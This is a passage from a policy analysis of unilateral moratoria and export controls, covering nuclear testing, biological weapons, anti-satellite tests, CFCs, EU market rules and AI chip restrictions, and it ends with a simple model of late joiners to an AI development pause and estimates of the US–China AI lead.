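Pressure to resume testing was stronger in the United States than in Britain. American generals and weapons laboratories had pressed Eisenhower and then Kennedy to resume, while Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds great reluctance in the British government and no strong lobbying from its military or atomic scientists. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September 1961 but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere.

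The tests that followed the moratorium's collapse may have cancelled out everything the moratorium achieved. At the average rate for 1953 to 1958, almost 40 atmospheric tests a year, the 34-month pause prevented about 110. The United States and the Soviet Union then tested more than 200 weapons over sixteen months in 1961 and 1962, about 150 more than at the old rate. This comparison understates the moratorium's effect a little, because testing had been accelerating before it began. But both sides had used the pause to devise experiments, and the Soviet Union had also prepared to carry them out.

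### What the treaty of 1963 settled

The negotiators in Geneva had failed mainly because they could not agree on inspections. Seismometers could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. They usually asked for 20 inspections a year, meant to sample 20% of unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. The Soviets usually offered three, which Khrushchev considered generous because he thought the inspectors would be spies. He wrote in his memoirs that the inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

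The number of inspections mattered because it determined the chance of catching a secret test. The American figures imply about 100 unidentified events a year. If inspectors picked sites at random and could always recognise a test, 20 inspections would have a 20% chance of catching a single secret test and about a 67% chance of catching at least one of five. With three inspections, the chances would fall to 3% and 14%. Some American officials argued that an imperfect system would still deter cheating, and by 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections, but the Soviets would not go above three.

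The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed in August 1963, avoided the problem by allowing underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It bans explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, all of which other countries can detect from outside. Once the negotiators had dropped inspections, they finished the text in Moscow in less than two weeks.

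The treaty ended nearly all the fallout from American, Soviet and British tests, but it did little to slow the arms race. Countries have carried out about 1,500 underground tests, roughly three times as many as in the atmosphere, and most came after 1963. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, weapons designers learned to do underground almost everything they had thought required open-air tests, and used underground tests to perfect missiles carrying several warheads.

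France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France carried out 46 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1974, and China carried out more than twenty between 1964 and 1980. A French defence of the tests, reproduced by the European history archive CVCE, argues that France had to have nuclear weapons because the existing nuclear powers were keeping theirs. Their refusal is easy to understand, since a ban would have held back France and China more than countries that had already tested hundreds of times.

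France and China have never joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, yet both stopped testing in the atmosphere. France did so through binding declarations in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice. China announced in 1986 that it would not test in the atmosphere again. By then both countries could test underground, so they gave up much less than they would have in 1963. The treaty had also made them stand out as the only countries still sending fallout across borders.

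### Why the moratorium of 1985 failed and those of the 1990s spread

In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the United States went on testing. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, but in December 1986 his colleagues prepared to end it. A leadership paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1986) proposed announcing that the Soviet Union would resume testing only after the first American test of 1987, and would stop again whenever the Americans did. It also gave officials a week to propose Soviet tests for 1987. The Americans tested in early February 1987 and the Soviets followed later that month.

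The Reagan administration believed it needed tests to develop new weapons and keep old ones reliable, and it dismissed the moratorium as propaganda. The Soviet paper did list exerting "further pressure on the US" as one purpose of the announcement. But the moratorium had some effect on American politics. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year if the Soviets also held back, though Congress later dropped the provision. That summer the Soviets also let American seismologists set up instruments near their main test site, under an agreement between scientists rather than a treaty.

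Gorbachev tried again in October 1991, and this time others followed. France suspended testing in April 1992. That October, the first President Bush signed a law he had opposed, which halted American tests for nine months and restricted them afterwards. President Clinton then extended the halt. Britain had to stop too, because it tested its weapons in Nevada.

The Soviet offer had hardly changed since 1985, but the Americans had much less reason to reject it. The Cold War was ending and the United States had stopped developing new warheads. The laboratories could also expect large budgets for computer simulation and for experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The United States had the most test data, and a worldwide halt would preserve that advantage. In the two-state model, the gain from testing had fallen until each side preferred to abstain if the other did.

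These moratoria also survived French tests like those the Soviet Union had blamed when it resumed testing in 1961. In June 1995 France's new president, Jacques Chirac, announced eight more tests after a three-year pause. The Moscow Times' *Can French Ride Test Storm?* reported that he called them necessary for the safety of the arsenal and that France still supported completing a global test ban the following year. Paradowski (2021) describes worldwide protests that damaged France's relations with Pacific countries. France carried out six of the eight tests and stopped for good in January 1996. China, which had never paused, tested until July 1996.

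Neither the United States nor Russia used the French or Chinese tests as a reason to resume testing. Both wanted the treaty they were negotiating more than they wanted to test, and France had said in advance how many tests it planned and when they would end. Tests by an outside country threaten a moratorium much less when the countries observing it do not want to end it.

### A treaty that works without being in force

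The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size. It cannot take effect until 44 particular states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, so the list includes every country then likely to build a bomb. India objected to making the treaty depend on Indian consent and blocked the text at the negotiating conference. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

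Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed the treaty. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and Russia has revoked its ratification. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests or that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing. Most other countries have ratified the treaty, but it cannot enter into force until all 44 have done so.

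Testing nearly stopped anyway. The table leaves out alleged secret tests and counts explosions set off together at one site as one test.

| Country | Tests before the treaty opened | Tests since | Most recent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 0 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 715 | 0 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 0 | 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | 0 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 0 | 1996 |
| India | 1 | 2 | 1998 |
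| Pakistan | 0 | 2 | 1998 |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 | 2017 |
| **Total** | **2,046** | **10** | |

Nuclear tests have fallen from an average of 40 a year to one every three years. All ten tests since 1996 were by countries that had not signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though a country planning to test had an obvious reason not to sign. India and Pakistan declared moratoria after their 1998 tests and have kept them. India also has an outside incentive to keep its moratorium. It repeated the promise in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the group's export rule, and it could lose foreign reactor fuel if it tested again.

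Some of this is due to the CTBT rather than to declarations. Signing the treaty already obliges a country not to defeat its purpose, although Russia and the United States disagree about how far that duty still extends. The treaty also provides a monitoring network that all its members can use, which the moratorium of 1958 lacked. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna already runs about 300 of a planned 337 stations and laboratories. Some detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and others test the air for radioactive particles and gases.

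The monitoring network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. Robert Floyd, who runs the organisation, says its monitors can detect explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). That is a tenth of the five-kiloton level that the Geneva experts discussed in 1958. National declarations have been easier to trust because the signatories of an unratified treaty pay for the network that can check them.

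The network cannot confirm or rule out every suspected test. A country can muffle a small explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, a method that already worried American negotiators in 1959. If the CTBT were in force, a member could request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres, which would go ahead if 30 of the 51 countries on the treaty's council agreed. No country has this right today, partly because the United States, which complains most about secret tests, has not ratified the treaty.

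### The moratoria under strain

In November 2023 President Putin signed a law revoking Russia's ratification of the CTBT. Russian officials said that they were matching the United States, which had never ratified, and that Russia would not test unless the Americans did. Russia remains a signatory and still hosts monitoring stations, so the law changed little in practice. But the Russian halt now depends mainly on a conditional promise, much like the one made in 1959.

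On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that it is the Department of Energy that tests nuclear weapons, and that it regularly does so without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests. A few days later his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin, meanwhile, asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

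In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, took the announcement further, saying that the United States would return to testing at the level of alleged Russian and Chinese tests, which he described as small. He accused China of having set off a muffled explosion in June 2020, which China denied. Floyd's organisation said that it had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and CSIS found no conclusive evidence of one. The evidence of cheating is weak, but cheating can't be ruled out because explosions this small may go undetected.

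In March a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out underground explosions. He also said that secret testing by Russia and China put the United States at an "intolerable" disadvantage. Cooperation in an assurance game breaks down when the players lose trust in each other in this way.

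There is a good case that American tests would be a mistake even if the accusations are true. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) agreed that other countries would respond with full tests of their own and catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out half of all nuclear tests in history, so it would probably learn less from a new round than Russia and especially China would.

That advantage helps explain why the American moratorium has lasted since 1992, under six presidents, with very little law to support it. The act that Bush signed banned tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, and India did so in 1998. Presidents have been free to resume testing since then and have chosen not to. Simon Cleobury, an arms control specialist writing for RSIS, a research school in Singapore, argues that a moratorium gains value the longer states keep it, because breaking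 it becomes politically damaging. This is plausible, but the lack of a military need for tests may explain American restraint at least as much.

Declarations have been durable only when the countries making them had little to gain from testing. A treaty would not remove the incentive to test, and its members could still leave, but leaving would take longer. The CTBT would require six months' notice, during which other governments could protest, bargain or prepare. In 1961 the Soviet Union secretly prepared its test sites for months, then gave about two days' notice before it resumed testing.

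## How can one state's rule spread to others?

Nuclear test moratoria spread in the 1990s partly because several governments had lost interest in testing at about the same time. A government that wants others to adopt a rule they don't already favour has to give them a reason. It can set an example and hope they follow, restrict trade with countries that refuse, make compliance a condition of selling in its market, or withhold something they need and cannot easily make.

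### Giving up biological weapons first

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. He did not make this depend on what the Soviet Union did. The army had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons are also cheap, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, warned that by developing them the United States was showing poorer countries how to threaten it.

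Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone before Nixon renounced them, but the Soviet Union insisted on covering chemical weapons too. It dropped that demand in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Nixon's decision helped because American negotiators no longer had a biological weapons programme to protect. It is harder to say whether the decision changed many governments' minds, since most of the convention's 189 members had never had such weapons.

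The Soviet Union, whose restraint mattered most to the United States, did not follow the example. Soviet leaders signed the convention and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that worked on weapons using anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow admitted to the weapons programme only in 1992.

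Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, said after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans were hiding a programme, just as the Soviets were, and the convention gave them no right to inspect. In December 1991 Alibek toured former American weapons sites during an exchange of visits and concluded that the Americans had been telling the truth.

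If Soviet leaders thought as Alibek did, they were in an assurance game, and inspections in the 1970s might have prevented much of the programme. But his account may be too kind to them, because a secret monopoly on biological weapons could have appealed to them even if they had believed Nixon. Russia has also never opened its main military biology institutes to foreign inspectors. The United States did not restart its programme when it learned of the Soviet one, which suggests that it would have given up these weapons whatever others did.

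### The pledge not to blow up satellites

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of *direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles*, which rise from the Earth's surface to hit a satellite. Carnegie Endowment (2022) calls this the first voluntary moratorium of its kind and notes that no international law prohibits the tests. Debris from a test can stay in low orbit for decades and threaten other countries' satellites. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *UK and South Korea Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests*, a Russian test in November 2021 endangered the International Space Station, and more than a thousand hazardous pieces remained in orbit nearly a year later.

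The pledge followed a change in American diplomacy. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* reports that the United States had opposed a Russian and Chinese draft treaty on weapons in space without offering an alternative. The United States and its allies then stopped arguing about which objects count as weapons and began trying to identify irresponsible behaviour, which is much easier to check. Several countries have radars that can detect a new cloud of debris, but a satellite's purpose is open to dispute because almost any satellite that can manoeuvre could ram another.

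Other governments joined the US commitment not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. Canada did so in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). In December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same commitment. The Stimson Center later counted 34 countries that had joined the United States.

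Only China, India, Russia and the United States have ever destroyed satellites in tests, and China, India and Russia have not joined the US pledge to stop. Russia and China voted against the UN resolution against such tests, and India abstained. Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti satellite weapons tests* noted in October 2022 that the United States was the only country in the pledge with a demonstrated anti-satellite capability. The pledge could still discourage newcomers such as Japan and France, which could probably build anti-satellite missiles.

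The United States also gives up little by making the pledge. It showed in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite, and it has more satellites to lose to debris than anyone else. SpacePolicyOnline calls the pledge "very narrow" because it covers only tests that create debris. A country that makes the pledge can still build anti-satellite missiles, fire them at an empty point in space, or attack satellites by other means. Russia and China therefore have reason to see the pledge as a way to protect American satellites without limiting American weapons.

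Nobody destroyed a satellite with such a missile in the four years after the Russian test, but that is weak evidence that the pledge works. It had happened four times in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021. If these events occur at random at that rate, the chance of four years without one is about a third.

### Banning spray cans at home

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that *chlorofluorocarbons* (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were rising into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The United States then accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use (Sunstein, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2007).

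American shoppers began buying fewer CFC aerosols before their government banned them. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), a press release from the Environmental Protection Agency, reports that aerosols released 511 million pounds of fluorocarbons in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977. In 1978 the EPA and two other agencies banned CFC propellants in all but essential products. Sunstein reports that production then fell by nearly 95%. On these figures, roughly two fifths of the total fall came before the ban.

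The effect on world use was large but temporary. Aerosols made up about half of CFC use worldwide in 1974. If the share was similar in the United States, a 95% cut there removed about 24% of the world total (0.5 for the US share of world use × 0.5 for aerosols × 0.95). Remaining use had to grow by 31% to cancel that, which takes about seven years at 4% a year. Something like this happened. According to a report from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, global CFC production rose again by several percent a year, and this was a main reason for renewed interest in regulation. The ban had applied only to aerosols, and other uses kept growing, including in the United States.

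Sweden, Canada, Norway and Denmark also banned CFC sprays, but the European Community refused. Its public was less worried, and CFC exports earned Britain a good deal of foreign currency. In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to copy its ban, which would cost Europeans a lot and Americans almost nothing more. American delegates had also weakened their own example in 1982 when, according to Sunstein, they said they would not have banned sprays in 1977 if they had known what they had since learned. Talks were still stuck in 1984.

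Two developments changed the negotiations. A 1985 paper reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, which made a theoretical danger look real. American industry also changed sides. DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that American companies expected ever stricter rules at home and preferred uniform international rules that would bind their competitors too. DuPont, the largest producer, wanted as many countries as possible to join an agreement so that CFC production would not move to countries outside it. The national rule therefore spread regulation more by giving American companies a reason to want their rivals regulated than by inspiring other governments.

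Europeans suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes for CFCs and wanted a treaty in order to sell them, but DeSombre finds that they were wrong. DuPont stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, except in sprays, and resumed only in 1986. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so developing them made sense only if customers would have to buy them. The suspicion still did some damage, because a government that doubts the motive behind a rule is less likely to treat the rule as evidence of danger.

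### Closing the market to outsiders

The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). They agreed to halve their production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. The protocol restricts members' trade in these chemicals with non-members, so a country that needs to import CFCs has a reason to join.

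The earlier invented example shows why this kind of pressure needs many members. Each of 200 countries lost 1 unit by showing restraint, which gave every country 0.4, so any one country gained 0.6 by staying out. Suppose an outsider also loses 0.01 in trade for each country that has joined. With ten members, it loses only 0.1 and is still better off outside. With more than 60, it loses more than the 0.6 it gains by staying out, so it joins. The trade rule turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but only after someone has assembled the first 60 members. A single country could supply much of that pressure alone only if its market were very large.

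The trade limits did not work on countries that could make their own CFCs. China and India stayed out of the protocol at first, and forecasters expected them to account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. If they had traded with other non-members, they could have created a second CFC market outside the protocol. The protocol had given poorer countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but they also wanted money. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to pay for new equipment. China joined soon afterwards, and India followed in 1992. By early 1999 richer countries had paid more than $847 million into the fund.

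The payments also created bad incentives. DeSombre describes how China applied for money to convert one plant making halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, while it built others to increase its output. The fund's committee eventually refused to pay for such projects. High American taxes also raised the legal price of CFCs, and a black market appeared. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of goods smuggled. DeSombre argues that the taxes sped up the move to substitutes far more than the smuggling slowed it. This is believable because most illegal CFCs went into old car air conditioners that owners would soon scrap.

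The protocol also penalised countries that had acted early. Resources for the Future's *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* notes that the protocol required equal percentage cuts from 1986 levels, and the United States had given up most aerosol use by then. For example, if two countries each used 100 tonnes in 1974 and only one gave up sprays, they might have used 50 and 100 tonnes in 1986. If both then had to halve their use, the first would have to reach 25 tonnes by cutting refrigeration and other harder uses, while the second could reach 50 just by giving up sprays. A state that expects a treaty later therefore has some reason to delay its own rule, unless the negotiators promise to count early cuts.

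Even so, Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained from making the protocol's cuts alone. Government analysts expected ozone loss to cause more than five million additional American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, a harm far larger than the cost of preventing some of it. Ozone was therefore an easier case than most, because the United States didn't have to fear ending up worse off if other countries cheated, though it could not protect the ozone layer for long without their cooperation.

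Under the treaty, two thirds of the members, including majorities of both richer and poorer countries, can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the change binds even members that voted against it. Members used this power to turn the 50% cut in the main CFCs into a complete phase-out in richer countries by 1996. Separate national laws could not easily have achieved this, because dozens of legislatures would have had to make the same change.

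### The return of a banned chemical

Members agreed to end production of CFC-11, once the second most abundant CFC, by 2010. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Old refrigerators and insulation still leak the gas, but those leaks should shrink over time, so the rise puzzled scientists, as ACHR News reported in *The Mysterious Increase In CFC-11 Emissions Has Scientists Baffled*.

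In 2019 researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan, combined with wind records, to trace at least 40% to 60% of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators from an environmental group had already found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories, seized illegal chemicals and tightened enforcement. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

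Scientists detected the cheating with instruments that mostly belonged to research networks and would have worked just as well without a treaty. But under the protocol, China had promised to stop production and had accepted money to do so, which made the finding embarrassing and gave other governments grounds to complain. The Chinese government also seems not to have wanted the production, so it was enforcing a rule against its own companies rather than giving up something it valued. A government that had backed the breach itself would probably have been harder to persuade.

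### Selling to Europeans

A government can regulate foreign companies without their own governments' consent by deciding what they may sell in its market. The European Union does this more than anyone. Its data protection law applies to any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based, and fines can reach 4% of the company's worldwide sales.

When the European Union restricts a product, many companies follow its rule everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the *Brussels effect*. She argues that it happens because the European market is too big to abandon and running two sets of products often costs more than applying the strictest rule to all of them. Suppose a chemical company would lose 20 in profit by leaving Europe. Complying everywhere would cost it 10, while complying only in Europe would cost 17, including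 15 for a separate production line, so it complies everywhere. If the company sold software instead, a separate version might cost only 1 rather than 15, so it would comply only in Europe. If both options cost more than 20, the company would leave.

Companies have responded to European rules by applying them worldwide, applying them only in Europe, or withholding products from Europe. When the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights under it to customers worldwide. Other companies changed their practices only for Europeans, and the *Los Angeles Times* blocked European readers from its website. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its AI models from European users, citing uncertainty about European regulation. Governments also copy European rules. Brazil passed a similar data protection law in 2018, which made it easier for companies to apply one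 policy in both places.

A state can use access to its market to influence only those developers who want to sell there. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to companies that put AI systems or models on the European market or whose systems produce results for use there. It exempts military systems, and it largely exempts research and development before a product goes on sale. An American or Chinese laboratory that built a dangerous model and used it only for its own research, or supplied it only to its country's military, would mostly fall outside the Act. Checks at the point of sale also come too late if the danger arises during development.

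A state can influence how products are developed abroad by restricting which ones can be sold in its market. Since 2013 the EU has banned the sale of new cosmetics whose makers tested them on animals to satisfy cosmetics rules, even if the testing took place outside the EU. It could similarly ban the sale of any AI model whose developer skipped safety checks during training. Such a ban would influence companies that expect large European sales, but it would give a government weapons programme no reason to comply. Regulators would also need evidence of what happened in a foreign laboratory, and only the company under investigation might be able to supply it.

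### Withholding AI chips

A government can withhold only what others can't easily get elsewhere. The United States classified encryption as a munition in 1954 and restricted its export for decades. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program for free, and anyone with a copy could make another. Activists printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts to mock the rules. By 2000 the government had dropped most restrictions on exporting commercial and open-source encryption.

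Advanced AI chips are much harder to copy. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful ones and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also cover some chips made abroad using American technology, which nearly all leading chipmakers depend on. These rules restrict other countries, as the nuclear suppliers' controls do, but leave American companies free to build AI as fast as they can.

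The United States can't cut off China's supply of advanced chips alone, because the supply chain runs through its allies. The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and most of the specialised memory comes from South Korea. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in early 2023 to restrict exports of some equipment, but their rules took effect months later, and Chinese chipmakers stocked up in the meantime. In the first quarter of 2024, China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales.

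Smuggling of AI chips into China is common, but its scale is unknown. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Sellers typically ship to a company in a third country, which sends the chips on. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent computing time on chips in foreign data centres, often legally.

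Companies also found substitutes. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits, and the United States tightened the limits a year later. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 2,000 of these chips to train the model that brought it worldwide attention around the start of 2025. But its founder had said in 2024 that his main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which is good evidence that the controls had some effect. Another Chinese company, Huawei, makes its own AI chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 that year, but he had an interest in defending the policy, and some outside analysts thought Huawei could make several times as many.

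The United States changed its policy on chip exports repeatedly in 2025. In January the Biden administration issued a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration scrapped it in May, before companies had to comply. In April the government stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July and then arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which does calculations more than six times as fast as the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. He announced this on the same day that prosecutors revealed the smuggling case, which involved H200s.

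By then the Chinese government had started discouraging its own companies from buying the H20. That makes sense for a country that expects its supplier to change its policy again. Once China has paid for its own chip industry, the industry will remain even if the controls are lifted, and the United States will have less to withhold next time. China had announced plans to become more self-sufficient in chips years before the controls, but they gave it a much stronger reason to hurry.

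China has also shown that it can withhold supplies itself. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. A month later it suspended the controls for a year under a truce in which the United States suspended an expansion of its own. A state that restricts exports to another country therefore has to check which of its imports that country could cut off in return.

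Supporters of chip controls can fairly argue that a rival without enough chips will fall behind whether or not it agrees that AI is dangerous. Setting an example, by contrast, depends on persuasion. But a Chinese official who sees the United States withholding chips while its own companies race ahead will probably conclude that it wants to win, not that it wants everyone to be careful. The controls slow the rival but, like Aschenbrenner's plan for a large American lead, also give it a stronger reason to race. They might lead to shared restraint if the United States offered to relax them in return for limits that both sides could check, but that agreement would probably be a treaty or something close to one.

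| Route and case | What it requires | Treaty or no treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Example: biological weapons | Little to gain from the weapon, and proof that the first state has stopped | Led to a treaty, which lacked the inspections it needed |
| Example: anti-satellite tests | Little to gain from more tests, and tests that others can detect | Spread without a treaty, but not to the other three states that had destroyed satellites |
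| Trade pressure: CFCs | Enough members to make staying out costly, and payments to countries that can supply themselves | National bans helped lead to a treaty, and worldwide cuts needed one |
| Market access: EU rules | A market too large to abandon, and products that are costly to make in two versions | Works without a treaty for many products, but seldom reaches research or military use |
| Control of supply: AI chips | A product that few can make, allies who also withhold it, and a steady policy | Slowed China somewhat without a treaty, but shared restraint would need an agreement |

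## When do late-joining states undo a pause?

States seldom all adopt a rule at the same time. While the first adopters pause, others can keep developing the technology, and by the time they adopt the rule, there may be little left to prevent.

### Three ways to be late

A holdout that already has the means can carry on developing the technology, as France did when it tested its first bomb in 1960 during the other powers' moratorium. A *late joiner* keeps developing the technology after others have accepted the restriction, and accepts it only later. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, and had built most of its arsenal in those years.

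Governments planning a pause can easily overlook states that cannot afford the technology at first but become capable years into the pause because the cost has fallen. Pressure may stop a holdout, and good terms of entry may bring in a late joiner sooner, but neither helps with a state that nobody yet counts as capable.

### A leader that stops and a follower that doesn't

The model below is a deliberately simple one and comes from no published study. One state, the leader, stops developing a technology at month 0, and another, the follower, carries on. Three numbers describe the situation:

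- The *lead*, *L*, is the number of months the follower would need, at the leader's pace before the pause, to reach the leader's present level.
- The *danger threshold* is the level of capability that the pause should keep everyone below. It lies *D* months beyond the leader's present level, again at the leader's old pace.
- The *catch-up speed*, *r*, is the follower's rate of progress during the pause, as a fraction of the leader's rate before it.

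The follower has to make *L* months of progress to catch up, which takes *L*/*r* months, and *L* + *D* months of progress to reach the threshold, which takes (*L* + *D*)/*r* months. If it joins the pause at month *T*, it has made *rT* months of progress and moved the frontier up by *rT* − *L*, or not at all if *rT* is smaller than *L*.

Suppose the leader is 4 months ahead and pauses 12 months before it would have reached the threshold.

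| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The follower draws level | Month 8 | Month 4 |
| The follower reaches the threshold, if the leader stays paused | Month 32 | Month 16 |
| Rise in the frontier, if the follower joins at month 12 | 2 months | 8 months |
| Someone reaches the threshold, if the leader resumes once level | Month 20 | Month 16 |

A lone pause delays the danger in both columns, by 20 months if the follower moves at half the leader's old pace and by 4 months if it matches that pace. The pause would bring the danger forward only if *r* were above (*L* + *D*)/*D*, here 1.33, which means the follower would have to progress more than a third faster than the leader did before pausing.

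But if the leader stays paused, the follower reaches the threshold first. Whether it is better for the follower to reach it in month 32 than for the leader to reach it in month 12 depends on how much safer people can make the technology in the extra 20 months, and on how much less careful the follower is. Someone who thinks nobody could control the technology at month 12 will want the delay whoever comes first, but someone who mainly fears the follower's government will not.

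A leader that resumes as soon as the follower catches up avoids being overtaken, but it loses the lead it had. At *r* = 1, both then reach the threshold at month 16, and neither can slow down again without falling behind. At *r* = 0.5, the leader pulls away again and is 6 months ahead when it reaches the threshold at month 20. Without the pause, it would have been 10 months ahead.

The leader may also move faster after resuming than it did before the pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes *compute overhang*, in which chips keep improving during a pause, so developers can make a sudden jump when it ends. If better chips accounted for half of the leader's earlier progress and kept improving through an eight-month pause, the leader could make up four months of progress almost at once and reach the threshold at month 16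 instead of month 20.

The same account describes a plan to pause as late as possible. If the West is on the verge of building dangerous AI and China is two years away, the West could pause for "1.9999 years" and still get there first. Pausing late would also give safety researchers more advanced systems to study. In the model, this means stopping with *D* close to zero, which removes the margin for error. With *D* at 12 and *r* at 0.5, a follower that catches up with the paused leader is still 24 months from the threshold, but with *D* at zero it crosses the threshold as soon as it catches up. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that perhaps nobody will know when they are on the verge of danger or how far ahead they are, and reports that supporters of the plan want to be very conservative about both.

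### How large is the lead in AI?

The most widely quoted measure compares *open-weight* AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones, which are available only through their developers. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the open model with the highest score on an index that combines many tests, and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than it. A stricter version, which requires the open model to have the higher score outright, gives a lag of six months. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

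This figure is only a proxy for the gap between China and the United States. The highest-scoring open models in early 2026 were Chinese, but American companies also release open models, and Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. It also notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. Both would make the true gap larger than four months. A secret government programme in China could make it smaller without showing up in any comparison of published models.

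The estimated gap between American and Chinese AI models depends heavily on the choice of test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while the developer's own figures implied about two (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall, a lag of six months. In cyberattack skills, the field that worries governments most, it matched one from February, a lag of four months.

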